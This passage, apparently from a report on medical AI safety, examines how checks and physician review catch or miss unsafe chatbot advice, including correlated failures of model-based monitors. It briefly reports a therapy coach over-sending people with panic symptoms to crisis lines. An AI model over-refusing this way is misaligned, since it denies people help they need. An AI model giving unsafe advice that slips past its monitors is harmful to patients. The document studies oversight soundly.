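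One of the paper's examples suggests that they might disagree with the scorers. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. GPT-4o-mini on its own tells her to ask her healthcare provider, adding that low doses may help women at risk of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) but that regular or high doses are typically not advised. The paper rates this answer 4 out of 5 for danger. The replacement says that aspirin is sometimes used and can pose risks, and refers her to her obstetrician or midwife. It leaves out the warning about regular doses, which she would need if she were considering aspirin for a headache. The paper acknowledges that the system may be too cautious with low-risk questions and that it has no clinician oversight.

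### When two checks miss the same errors

Adding a check helps only if it catches errors that the others miss. Suppose an app produces 1,000 unsafe replies and has two checks, each of which misses 10% of them. The first lets 100 through. If the second fails independently of the first, it misses 10 of those, so 1% of the original errors reach patients. If it fails on exactly the same cases, all 100 get through and it has achieved nothing. In general:

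share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If two safety checks each miss 10% of unsafe advice, a developer might multiply the rates and expect only 1% to get past both. This assumes that the second check works as well on the cases the first one missed as on other cases. It usually does worse, because some cases are hard for both.

The correlation between two checks' failures gives a rough idea of how much worse they perform together than independent checks would. A correlation of 0 means they fail independently, and 1 means they fail on the same cases. If each check misses a share m of errors and the correlation is r, both miss the same error in a share m² + r × m × (1 − m) of cases. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five language models tried 500 everyday calculations, and the correlation between any two models' results ranged from about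 0.38 to 0.65. With r in that range and m at 10%, both checks would miss about 4% to 7% of errors, compared with 1% if they failed independently. This is only an illustration, because the models were doing calculations, not checking medical advice.

Similar models tend to make similar mistakes. They learn from much of the same text, so a false claim that is common there can end up in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and, in a larger set of 349 models, between those with the same architecture. More accurate models also overlapped more, even when different companies had made them, which is a problem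 for a developer who wants to use the two best models.

Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that the judges overrated models weaker than themselves. A judge marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. So if a chatbot wrongly treats two drugs as safe together and the model that screens its replies would make the same mistake, the screening model will pass the advice.

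Using more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but it was often outvoted. The same caution applies to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a jury of language models to score medical harm because physicians can't review enough replies.

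Choosing models that differ from one another helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with equally capable but less diverse groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, and on that benchmark they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. In a health app, leaving a question unanswered could be a good result if the app passed it to a clinician.

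*First, do NOHARM* tested three leading models reviewing one another's medical advice. A team with models from different companies scored on average 2.6 points higher than a model reviewing itself. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more, and some combinations did worse than a single good model. A developer should therefore use the strongest model as the final reviewer, and preferably have a different model write the reply.

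Checks can also fail together because they use the same data. If Carol types 80 instead of 60, the plausibility check, the dose limit and the second model all start from 80, and all of them may pass it even though they work differently. Catching the error takes information from another source, such as a photograph of her plate or a record of what she usually eats for lunch.

### Hazard logs and the standards behind them

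Developers are supposed to think through failures like these before release and record them in a hazard log, a list of the ways a product could hurt someone and what the maker has done about each. Gro Health says that each entry in its log gives the hazard's number, name, description, possible clinical impact, possible causes and existing controls, and that its clinical safety team then estimates the risk.

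A log entry for Carol's calculator might name the hazard as an excessive mealtime dose and its impact as severe hypoglycaemia or death. The causes would include mistyped carbohydrate amounts and unlogged insulin, and the controls would be the 200 g entry limit and the 15-unit maximum. Neither control stops an 80 g typing error, and the log is useful only if someone reads it closely enough to notice such gaps.

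*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains the rules for NHS England. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, including software, requires the manufacturer to identify, evaluate and control hazards and document the remaining risk throughout the product's life. England has two further standards for health IT systems. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, which has to assess the risks in its own setting. Both call for a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety. Gro Health names its officer, the physician Amit Kaura, on its public page, so a worried user at least knows whom to contact.

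The standards also differ in what manufacturers must disclose and to whom. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can keep its risk file private and must disclose only the remaining risks, for example in the instructions. Under DCB0129, it must give the organisation deploying the system a safety case report that sets out the hazards and controls. Neither standard requires the manufacturer to show Carol the hazard log.

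The English standards may not cover an app that a patient downloads herself. Shahidipour notes that they don't apply to standalone medical software outside a health IT system, even when the NHS uses it. ISO 14971 still applies if the software is a medical device, but ISO's newest guidance on applying that standard to machine learning (ISO, 2026) excludes large language models and generative AI. Makers of medical chatbots therefore have less specific guidance than makers of other machine-learning devices, even though chatbot failures are harder to list in advance.

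NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that the current versions don't adequately address AI. Its focus groups also found the means of enforcing the standards insufficient. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. Recent legislation allows future versions to be binding, including on IT suppliers. The consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

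In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues used freedom-of-information requests to find out how well NHS organisations follow the existing standards (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). The replies covered 14,747 deployments of digital tools, counting a tool once for each organisation that used it. Where organisations gave details of safety paperwork, 17.3% of deployments had documents for both standards and 70.1% had none. Without these documents, a hospital can't tell which hazards the maker considered, or which controls the maker left for the hospital to put in place. Missing documents don't prove that a tool is unsafe, however, and some organisations may have been unable to find theirs.

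## Ways a physician can review automated advice

A hazard log covers only failures someone thought of, so some makers also have a physician review what their software tells patients. Which harms the review can prevent depends largely on when it happens.

If a chatbot again answered Carol's two o'clock message by recommending rest and small sips of water, almost any doctor who read the exchange would worry about her heart.

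In prior review, a clinician approves the advice before the patient receives it. The bad reply would never reach Carol, but she would have to wait until a doctor was free to read it, and during a heart attack the wait could harm her. In live supervision, a clinician watches the exchange as it happens and can stop it immediately.

Retrospective review takes place after the patient has received the advice. If a doctor reads every case within minutes, someone can still phone Carol and send an ambulance, but a review the next morning may protect only later patients. When doctors read just a sample, probably nobody reads Carol's case. Some services have clinicians read only the cases that the software flags. That would help Carol only if the software had recognised the danger, in which case it probably would not have recommended rest.

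The time these methods take doctors differs just as much. Suppose a chat lasts 15 minutes and a doctor needs 3 minutes to read it. For 1,000 chats, reading them all takes 50 hours, whether the doctor does it before or after the advice goes out. Watching them all live takes 250 hours if each doctor watches one chat at a time. Reading a 5% sample takes two and a half hours. If the software flags 2% of the chats, reading the flagged ones takes one hour.

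### Prior review with g-AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a chatbot that takes a patient's medical history and works out possible diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe g-AMIE, a version they built that must leave individualised medical advice to a physician. They define this advice as a diagnosis, or a recommendation such as a test or treatment, tailored to the patient.

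One part of the system asks about the complaint and the patient's history, forms a list of possible diagnoses, asks further questions to choose between them, and summarises the answers for the patient to correct. A second part, the guardrail agent, checks every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, trying up to three times. After the chat, a third part drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps. A physician sees the note, the message and the full transcript on one screen, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

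The physician can open the case when convenient instead of being present during the chat. This saves the physician time, but the patient could wait minutes or hours, which matters much more for Carol at two in the morning than for someone with a rash.

To test the system, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios. Each scenario was run three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, often with some physician oversight). Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold individual advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the drafts without knowing who or what had produced them, and other physicians rated the results.

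| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the chat | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Warning signs asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

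These figures do not show that g-AMIE is a better clinician than the people in the other columns. Doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses during a consultation, and those in the study had no training in withholding them or in consulting by text. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a complete text consultation. The consultation times came from an earlier AMIE study, so the saving is only a rough estimate. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing human-written drafts, probably because g-AMIE's notes were much longer. Many of the reviewers' edits only shortened the notes, and in interviews the reviewers described editing as mentally demanding.

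About 12.5% of g-AMIE's output contained invented or misremembered details, a rate similar to that of the human clinicians. In one case, it left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note, then cited the lack of such pain as evidence against an inflamed gall bladder. The argument would look sound to a reviewer who read only the note. All three groups also sometimes failed to recommend more urgent care when the patient needed it. Reviewers often added that advice, but they could not phone the patient or call an ambulance from the screen, and several wanted more such options.

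Reviewers thought that about 40% of the sections they read needed a clinically significant change. But when the independent physicians compared g-AMIE's diagnoses before and after editing, they found that the edits had improved them in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in about 22%. Some of this could be chance, because a list of diagnoses that starts out good has more room to get worse. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have imagined different clinics, with different tests available.

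Vedadi and colleagues, all Google employees, list other limits. The scenarios were invented, actors played the patients, and the arrangement does not match any supervision that clinics use today. The reviewers had no special training in the arrangement, so practice might improve the results.

### Approving a report in one pass

Physicians can also review automated advice before it is sent as part of routine care. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts regular reports for people with long-term illnesses. It combines medication lists, device readings and a short dialogue with the patient into a few paragraphs on what happened, why it matters and what to do next. The draft notes any missing data. The physician reviews the report in one pass on a single page, with a chart next to the text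 it supports, and can edit it but must approve it before it goes to the patient.

The system also labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. If a patient has missed an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings for hypertension, a fixed rule makes the case urgent regardless of the other data. A week without glucose readings would therefore put Carol at the front of the queue. This precaution is sensible because missing readings can hide a problem. But many patients skip readings, and if half the queue is urgent, the label no longer helps the physician decide whom to see first.

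Three physicians tried the system on 24 cases and changed an estimated 8.3% of the content. They rated the drafts 4.86 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant as good as their own reports. One draft raised a minor concern, which the physician corrected. The physicians reported no time saving. They rated time and effort saved 4.79 on average, where 5 meant no different from writing the report themselves, which typically took 15 minutes or more.

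Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". The physicians remained responsible for every sentence, so they checked each one, however accurate the drafts were. This explanation is plausible, but the study recorded the physicians' impressions of the time taken, not the actual time, and three people are too few to support a firm conclusion. One of the three rated the system clearly worse than working alone.

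The finding does not necessarily conflict with the 40% saving for g-AMIE. Much of a consultation is spent asking questions and waiting for answers, and g-AMIE handles that part. The report system mostly replaces writing, and a physician who checks a report against the patient's data still has to do much of the work that precedes writing.

### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of AMIE that did present possible diagnoses to real patients. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it by text up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. AMIE took their history, then listed conditions and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their clinician. The clinician received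 the transcript and a summary before the appointment.

A physician watched every chat through a shared screen, with their own camera and microphone off. Supervisors had to stop the chat for any of four reasons:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the exchange with the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to end the session

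The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. After each one, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call to answer questions and correct errors. Supervisors added something in three cases. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's statement that the patient still needed an operation that had already been done. None of these problems was serious enough to stop a chat, so without the supervisors' remarks the patients would have left with wrong or missing information.

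A hundred chats without a stop is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a problem that occurs in a few percent of chats. If 3% of chats needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats (0.97 to the power of 100). The patients also knew a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with AMIE or test its limits.

The clinic had also removed many of the riskier cases. Staff had already decided that the patients did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. Patients had to have a single main complaint, speak English as their primary language and use a computer, because the screen-sharing did not work on a phone. Two more patients dropped out when their chats revealed a pregnancy and a mental health concern that had not been the stated reason for the visit.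 Carol would have failed several of these conditions, since she wrote from a phone at two in the morning about what might be an emergency. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the study could not test whether AMIE sends people to emergency care when they need it.

Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians reviewed the records of the 98 patients who had attended and decided on a final diagnosis for each. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 cases (90%). The list could be long. The right diagnosis was among the first three in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, and it often came from the clinician who saw the patient. That clinician may have read AMIE's list first, so the two were not fully independent. In the 46 cases confirmed by a test, the figures were somewhat lower but still high.

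AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The researchers stored these plans for comparison and never showed them to patients or clinicians. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan judged AMIE's and the clinic's plans equally good in 47 cases, preferred the clinic's in 26 and preferred AMIE's in 25. Their ratings for safety and appropriateness did not differ significantly, but they rated the clinic's plans as more practical and cost-effective. They rated two of AMIE's plans and none of the clinic's unfavourably for safety, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

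The comparison was somewhat uneven because the clinicians could examine the patient and read the full medical record as well as AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the chat. A language model had also rewritten every plan into the same short template to hide its source, which may have hidden some differences in quality. No patients followed AMIE's plans, so the study cannot show what would happen if they did.

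Live supervision used more physician time than any other arrangement here because a doctor had to be present for the whole chat. Older patients often took longer because they typed slowly and had more medications to list. Setting up the call was another obstacle, and about 7% of those enrolled could not finish because of device problems. The clinicians were meant to be a second safeguard, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues consider live supervision resource-intensive but useful while a system is new. According to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, a nationwide randomised study with the US provider Included Health is under way.

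### Review within 15 minutes

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members can ask a doctor questions. In 2024 it added Mo, a chatbot that answers patients directly while a general practitioner reviews its answers. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of Mo's use.

A GP must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and can hide a message, but must then take over the conversation. The GP can also stop Mo at any time, after which it never resumes. When the chat ends, the GP reviews all of it and contacts the patient to confirm or add to the advice. This review is retrospective because the patient sees Mo's messages first, but it is fast enough to have some of the benefits of live supervision.

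The system excluded 640 of 1,566 conversations because they concerned insurance or administration, or showed signs of mental distress. Alan offered Mo to patients in a random half of the remaining 926 conversations, and 298 patients completed a conversation with it. GPs rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively, rated 45 as poor, and hid 3. They judged no conversation dangerous overall, but flagged one for potentially dangerous inaccuracies. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

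Fifteen minutes is long compared with the conversations. Mo typically replied within seconds and patients within about a minute, and Mo sent about four messages per conversation. A GP who used the full 15 minutes could therefore find that the patient had read everything and left. Hiding a message at that point achieves little, and the patient's safety depends on the GP's follow-up message or phone call. That is soon enough if the advice was to book a blood test next week, but it may be too late if the advice was to inject 9 units of insulin now.

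The GP's closing message also gives someone a chance to notice what Mo left out, which ratings of individual messages are unlikely to show. But it requires staff, and Mo was available only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., so Carol could not have used it at two in the morning. Its users were also much younger than Carol, with an average age of about 32. Alan funded the study, and the GPs who rated Mo worked for the same chat service. Lizée and colleagues leave Mo's effect on physicians' workload to later research.

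### Samples and flagged cases

Some companies argue that reviewing everything is a mistake. Grow Therapy, which connects patients with therapists in the United States, offers an AI coach for use between sessions. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), Scult, Havlik and colleagues describe how the company oversaw about 350,000 of the coach's conversations over ten months.

A separate language model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts or a medical emergency. If the concern is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and alerts the patient's own therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The software triggers the review, as in the insulin trial where clinicians checked only dose changes above 30%. However, that trial used a fixed threshold, which is much easier to verify than a model's judgement of a conversation.

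Another model scores the quality of every conversation afterwards. Clinicians first read conversations with safety events, then a selection that favours those that scored badly or ran unusually long. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations, because otherwise they could not find out what the automatic scores miss.

Clinicians confirmed problems in low-scoring conversations about four times as often as in the rest. The scores can therefore help clinicians choose which conversations to review, but most of the problems may still be in the others. Suppose the 500 lowest-scoring of 10,000 conversations are flagged, and 20% of them are poor, compared with 5% of the rest. The flagged group then contains 100 poor conversations, and the rest contain 475. Clinicians who read only the flagged group would miss more than four-fifths of the poor ones. With the same fourfold difference,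 they would have to read the lowest-scoring 20% of all conversations to find half of the poor ones.

Reading a sample is better for finding patterns than for protecting individual patients. Grow Therapy's reviewers noticed that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, and the company adjusted the threshold. The change helped later users, but not those whose conversations the system had already interrupted.

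Scult and colleagues argue against having clinicians review every output because people are poor at watching for rare errors. They cite research in which even motivated volunteers struggled to stay alert for more than about half an hour. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it is wrong, makes the problem worse. Cost is a weaker objection than it may seem, because reading all the conversations at two minutes each would take about 11,800 hours, or roughly seven or eight full-time clinicians for the ten months, and Grow Therapy's network has more than 25,000. But waiting for approval would make conversations with the coach much slower. Three of the five authors work for the company and a fourth advises it, so they have an interest in the cheaper arrangement.

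Review on request also depends on the software detecting when its advice may be wrong. AMIE's confidence in its leading diagnosis rose during the Boston chats whether or not the diagnosis was right, so a rule that called a doctor only when AMIE's confidence was low would have missed many of its mistakes.

### The comparison with nurse practitioners and physician assistants

Medicine already has ways for one clinician to answer for another's work. Google Research likens the oversight of AMIE to that of clinicians in training, who see patients under close supervision and get feedback from senior doctors. Vedadi and colleagues make a similar comparison with nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Depending on the state and the job, these clinicians may practise independently within a defined scope, work under a written agreement with a physician that can include checks of their prescriptions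 or records, or carry out tasks that a physician delegates and closely supervises. Vedadi and colleagues place g-AMIE nearest to the written agreement, because it has a narrow task and a physician signs off the rest.

By that standard, the Boston study was very cautious. The clinic's nurse practitioners see patients without direct physician oversight, while a physician watched every AMIE chat and AMIE could not treat anyone.

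The comparison with a nurse practitioner is imperfect. A nurse practitioner has passed exams, holds a licence and can lose it. They can examine Carol, telephone her the next day and notice that she seems confused. When unsure, they can ask someone in person. In the g-AMIE study, nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' confidence in their own notes matched the independent ratings fairly well, whereas in Boston, AMIE's confidence did not indicate whether it was right.

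A supervising physician also gets to know the person they supervise and can check their work less closely as that person proves reliable. Utah's pilots of automated prescription renewals adapt this approach to software, but software can change without warning. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced AMIE's underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. They expected little loss of quality, but the supervisors' experience of the first 50 chats was with a different model and did not necessarily show how reliable the new one was.

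The chronic-disease report system does not learn from physicians' edits, whereas a trainee will probably remember a supervisor striking out a wrong dose. If the system misreads Carol's insulin record in the same way every month, her doctor will have to correct it every month.

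## What physician review catches and what it misses

Physician review can correct bad advice from an app only if the physician sees the case, recognises the error, has time to act on it, and is free to overrule the software. If any of these conditions fails, the patient gets the same bad advice with a doctor's approval.

### Seeing the case

A reviewer sees a record of the case written mostly by the patient and the software. A doctor reading Carol's log would reject the 61.1 units, but would have no reason to object to 9.1 units for a lunch mistyped as 80 g.

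Talking to the patient can reveal information missing from the record. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, an American virtual urgent care clinic. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat run by software from the company K Health. The software then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals for the physician to consider, and the physician sees the patient by video before deciding. Some patients mentioned a recent Covid infection only on the video call, or contradicted what they had typed about breathlessness, so a physician who approved advice from the chat alone would have missed this information.

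Physicians may also not look at the software's suggestions. At that clinic, they had to scroll down to find them, and Zeltzer and colleagues don't know how often they did.

Reviewers who check only the final answer can miss harmful decisions made on the way to it. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 300 patient cases in stages, releasing only the evidence available at each point, and had clinicians rate a sample of the decisions. In cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 35.2%. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent. These were simulated decisions about hospital patients, so the percentages don't transfer to a health app. But a service that advised a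 user for months and checked only whether they ended up on the right dose could also miss harmful advice it gave along the way.

### Recognising the error

Researchers test whether doctors notice wrong advice by deliberately putting errors in it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

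Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If those averages cover all six cases, and the flawed-advice group did as well as the other group on the three cases where its advice was sound, the difference on the other three was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. They had more than 12 minutes per case, whereas a reviewer might spend three minutes on a chat.

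Experience helps physicians catch wrong automated suggestions, but even very experienced physicians miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

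In both experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than it would be in a product fit for sale. A doctor whose software errs once in 200 cases has less reason to check carefully, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the trials may understate how often doctors miss them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, raises the possibility that planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

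Evidence from ordinary practice is mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports a physician review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics whose software commented on clinicians' notes. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of those recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. The clinicians using the software were treating the patients themselves, so they knew more than a remote reviewer would. But in 118 visits, which may overlap with those 115, the final notes no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first version. By these counts, the clinics may have benefited overall, but the counts don't reflect how serious each harm was.

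Better design can recover some of the loss. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, all receiving wrong advice in three. Half of them also saw the model's general accuracy figure and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). No group had error-free advice, so the trial can't show how much the wrong advice still lowered their scores. The traffic light also depends on models that tend to share mistakes, so it could be green when a doctor needs a warning.

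### Time to act

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, sets out the limit on reviewers' time. Let V be the number of outputs that need review, L the time to review one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. Review works as intended only while

V × L ≤ C

Reading the 1,000 chats from the previous section takes 50 hours at three minutes each. Suppose 20 of them contain unsafe advice and a doctor who takes the full three minutes recognises 80% of those. With 50 hours, the doctors catch 16 and miss 4. With 25 hours, they can read only half the chats, so they catch 8 and miss 12. The service's records then show 8 errors instead of 16, and a manager could easily conclude from them that the software had improved.

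Doctors might instead read all 1,000 chats in half the time. How much they would miss is unknown, because the trials above gave physicians plenty of time and only six cases. Reviewers' trust in the drafts probably matters as much as the time they have. In a non-medical experiment in *Counting the Bandages*, reviewers of client briefs were told that the drafts were wrong 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews they looked nothing up, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When reviewers were told the true rate, every review included a check and no wrong figure reached the client.

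Software meant to save clinicians time can also add to their work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which left them with unneeded drafts to read. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) summarises a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that drafts often missed the clinical context and needed editing.

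### Freedom to disagree

The New York clinicians used only 19.4% of the drafts, so they evidently felt free to ignore them. Rejecting a full management plan takes more effort than discarding a draft message, which a clinician can easily replace with a short one of their own.

Clinicians also reject good advice. In a Kenyan trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the software issued a red alert when its model classed a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of the cases.

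An objection also has to change the advice the patient receives. Chen and colleagues took 150 cases in which an AI system had made an error and tried different kinds of feedback. When they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, its next decision fixed the error 24.8% of the time. When they stated the problem, the right action and the reason, its next decision fixed the error 73.6% of the time. If Carol's reviewer rejects "rest and small sips of water" without comment, the next draft may recommend rest and dry toast instead.

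Within the next two decisions, a new, unrelated unsafe problem appeared after 30.2% of detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of bare rejections. One likely reason is that the system kept relying on the correction after newer test results had made it out of date. A doctor who corrects a draft therefore also has to read the drafts that follow.

### Agreement and correctness

Makers often report an agreement rate, the share of reviewed cases in which the clinician accepts the software's decision. This rate is easy to collect because it doesn't require finding out what happened to the patient, but it measures the software's correctness only if the clinician is always right.

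In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency physicians gave their own recommendation on 15,196 calls to a nurse phone line that used triage software. They agreed with the software in 56.0% of calls, recommended less urgent care in 34.0% and more urgent care in 10.0%. Since the software had recommended immediate care in almost three-quarters of the calls, the physicians probably spared many people a needless trip. They may also have kept a few people at home who should have gone, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how often either happened.

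Zeltzer and colleagues had four experienced physicians judge both the software and the treating physicians. The software and the treating physician agreed on everything, from diagnosis to drug dose and referral, in 262 of the 461 visits (56.8%). The judges examined all 199 disagreements and a random sample of 85 agreements, and the researchers weighted the scores to represent all the visits.

| Judges' rating | Software | Treating physician |
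|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The software's advice differed from the physician's in 43.2% of visits. Judges rated the software's advice better in 20.8% of visits, the physician's better in 11.3% and the two equal in the rest, so a disagreement does not by itself show that the software was wrong. The software was better at ordering urine tests and avoiding antibiotics for viral infections. The physicians were better at avoiding needless emergency referrals and adapting when a patient's account changed during the visit.

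The ten-point gap in optimal ratings deserves some scepticism. The judges knew which advice came from the software, K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the judging. The sample excluded 133 visits in which the software withheld its advice because of uncertainty about an emergency referral. The study also did not track whether patients recovered.

More worryingly for review, the judges rated both the software's advice and the physician's decision potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits in the same data. When the software's advice was potentially harmful, the physician's decision was too in roughly two cases out of three. If the two failed independently, both would be potentially harmful in about 0.13% of visits (2.8% × 4.6%). The 1.8% rests on only a handful of visits, and its confidence interval runs from 0.8% to 4.4%, but even the low end is several times what chance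 would produce. Some cases may have been hard for both, or the software may have misled the physician.

Judges are also fallible. In a pilot by Chen and colleagues, ten annotators with clinical backgrounds rated whether each of the same 50 AI errors could cause moderate or severe harm. Their agreement was 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zeltzer's judges reached 0.756 on a similar scale, but that figure includes scores they recorded after discussing the difficult cases.

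### Reviewers who have already read the answer

Doctors' agreement with the software is a poor measure of its accuracy if they see its answers before forming their own opinions, because the answers can sway them. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 of 100 cases and doctors always accept its correct answers. A doctor who works through the cases alone recognises 8 of the errors, so the agreement rate is 92%. A doctor who sees the answers first recognises only 4, so the rate is 96%, even though the software is no more accurate.

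*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the software's list 84.2% of the time. Because they could see the list, this figure reflects both the list's quality and its influence on their choices.

Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer. They cite an analysis of 58 cases in which the order also affected the model, which repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. They also propose sending the case to an uninvolved clinician if the doctor and the software disagree.

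Another proposal is for each clinic to compare its clinicians' errors with the model's before adopting a tool. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0% and both in 1.5%. Overall, the clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The overlap in the example is about twice that, so the model would catch fewer of the clinician's errors than its accuracy suggests.

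The audit is sound in principle but takes a lot of work, because somebody has to establish the right answer in every case and small samples provide little evidence. At these error rates, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass the proposed test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few clinics could judge that many cases. Review also saves much less time when doctors work through each case before seeing the model's answer, so a service would probably ask them to do this only for a sample.

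### What 250 clean cases can show

Makers may offer a run of reviewed cases as evidence that doctors can step back, as in the Utah prescription pilots that the next section covers. Suppose reviewers find no serious errors in 250 cases. By the calculation already used for the 100 Boston chats, if the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

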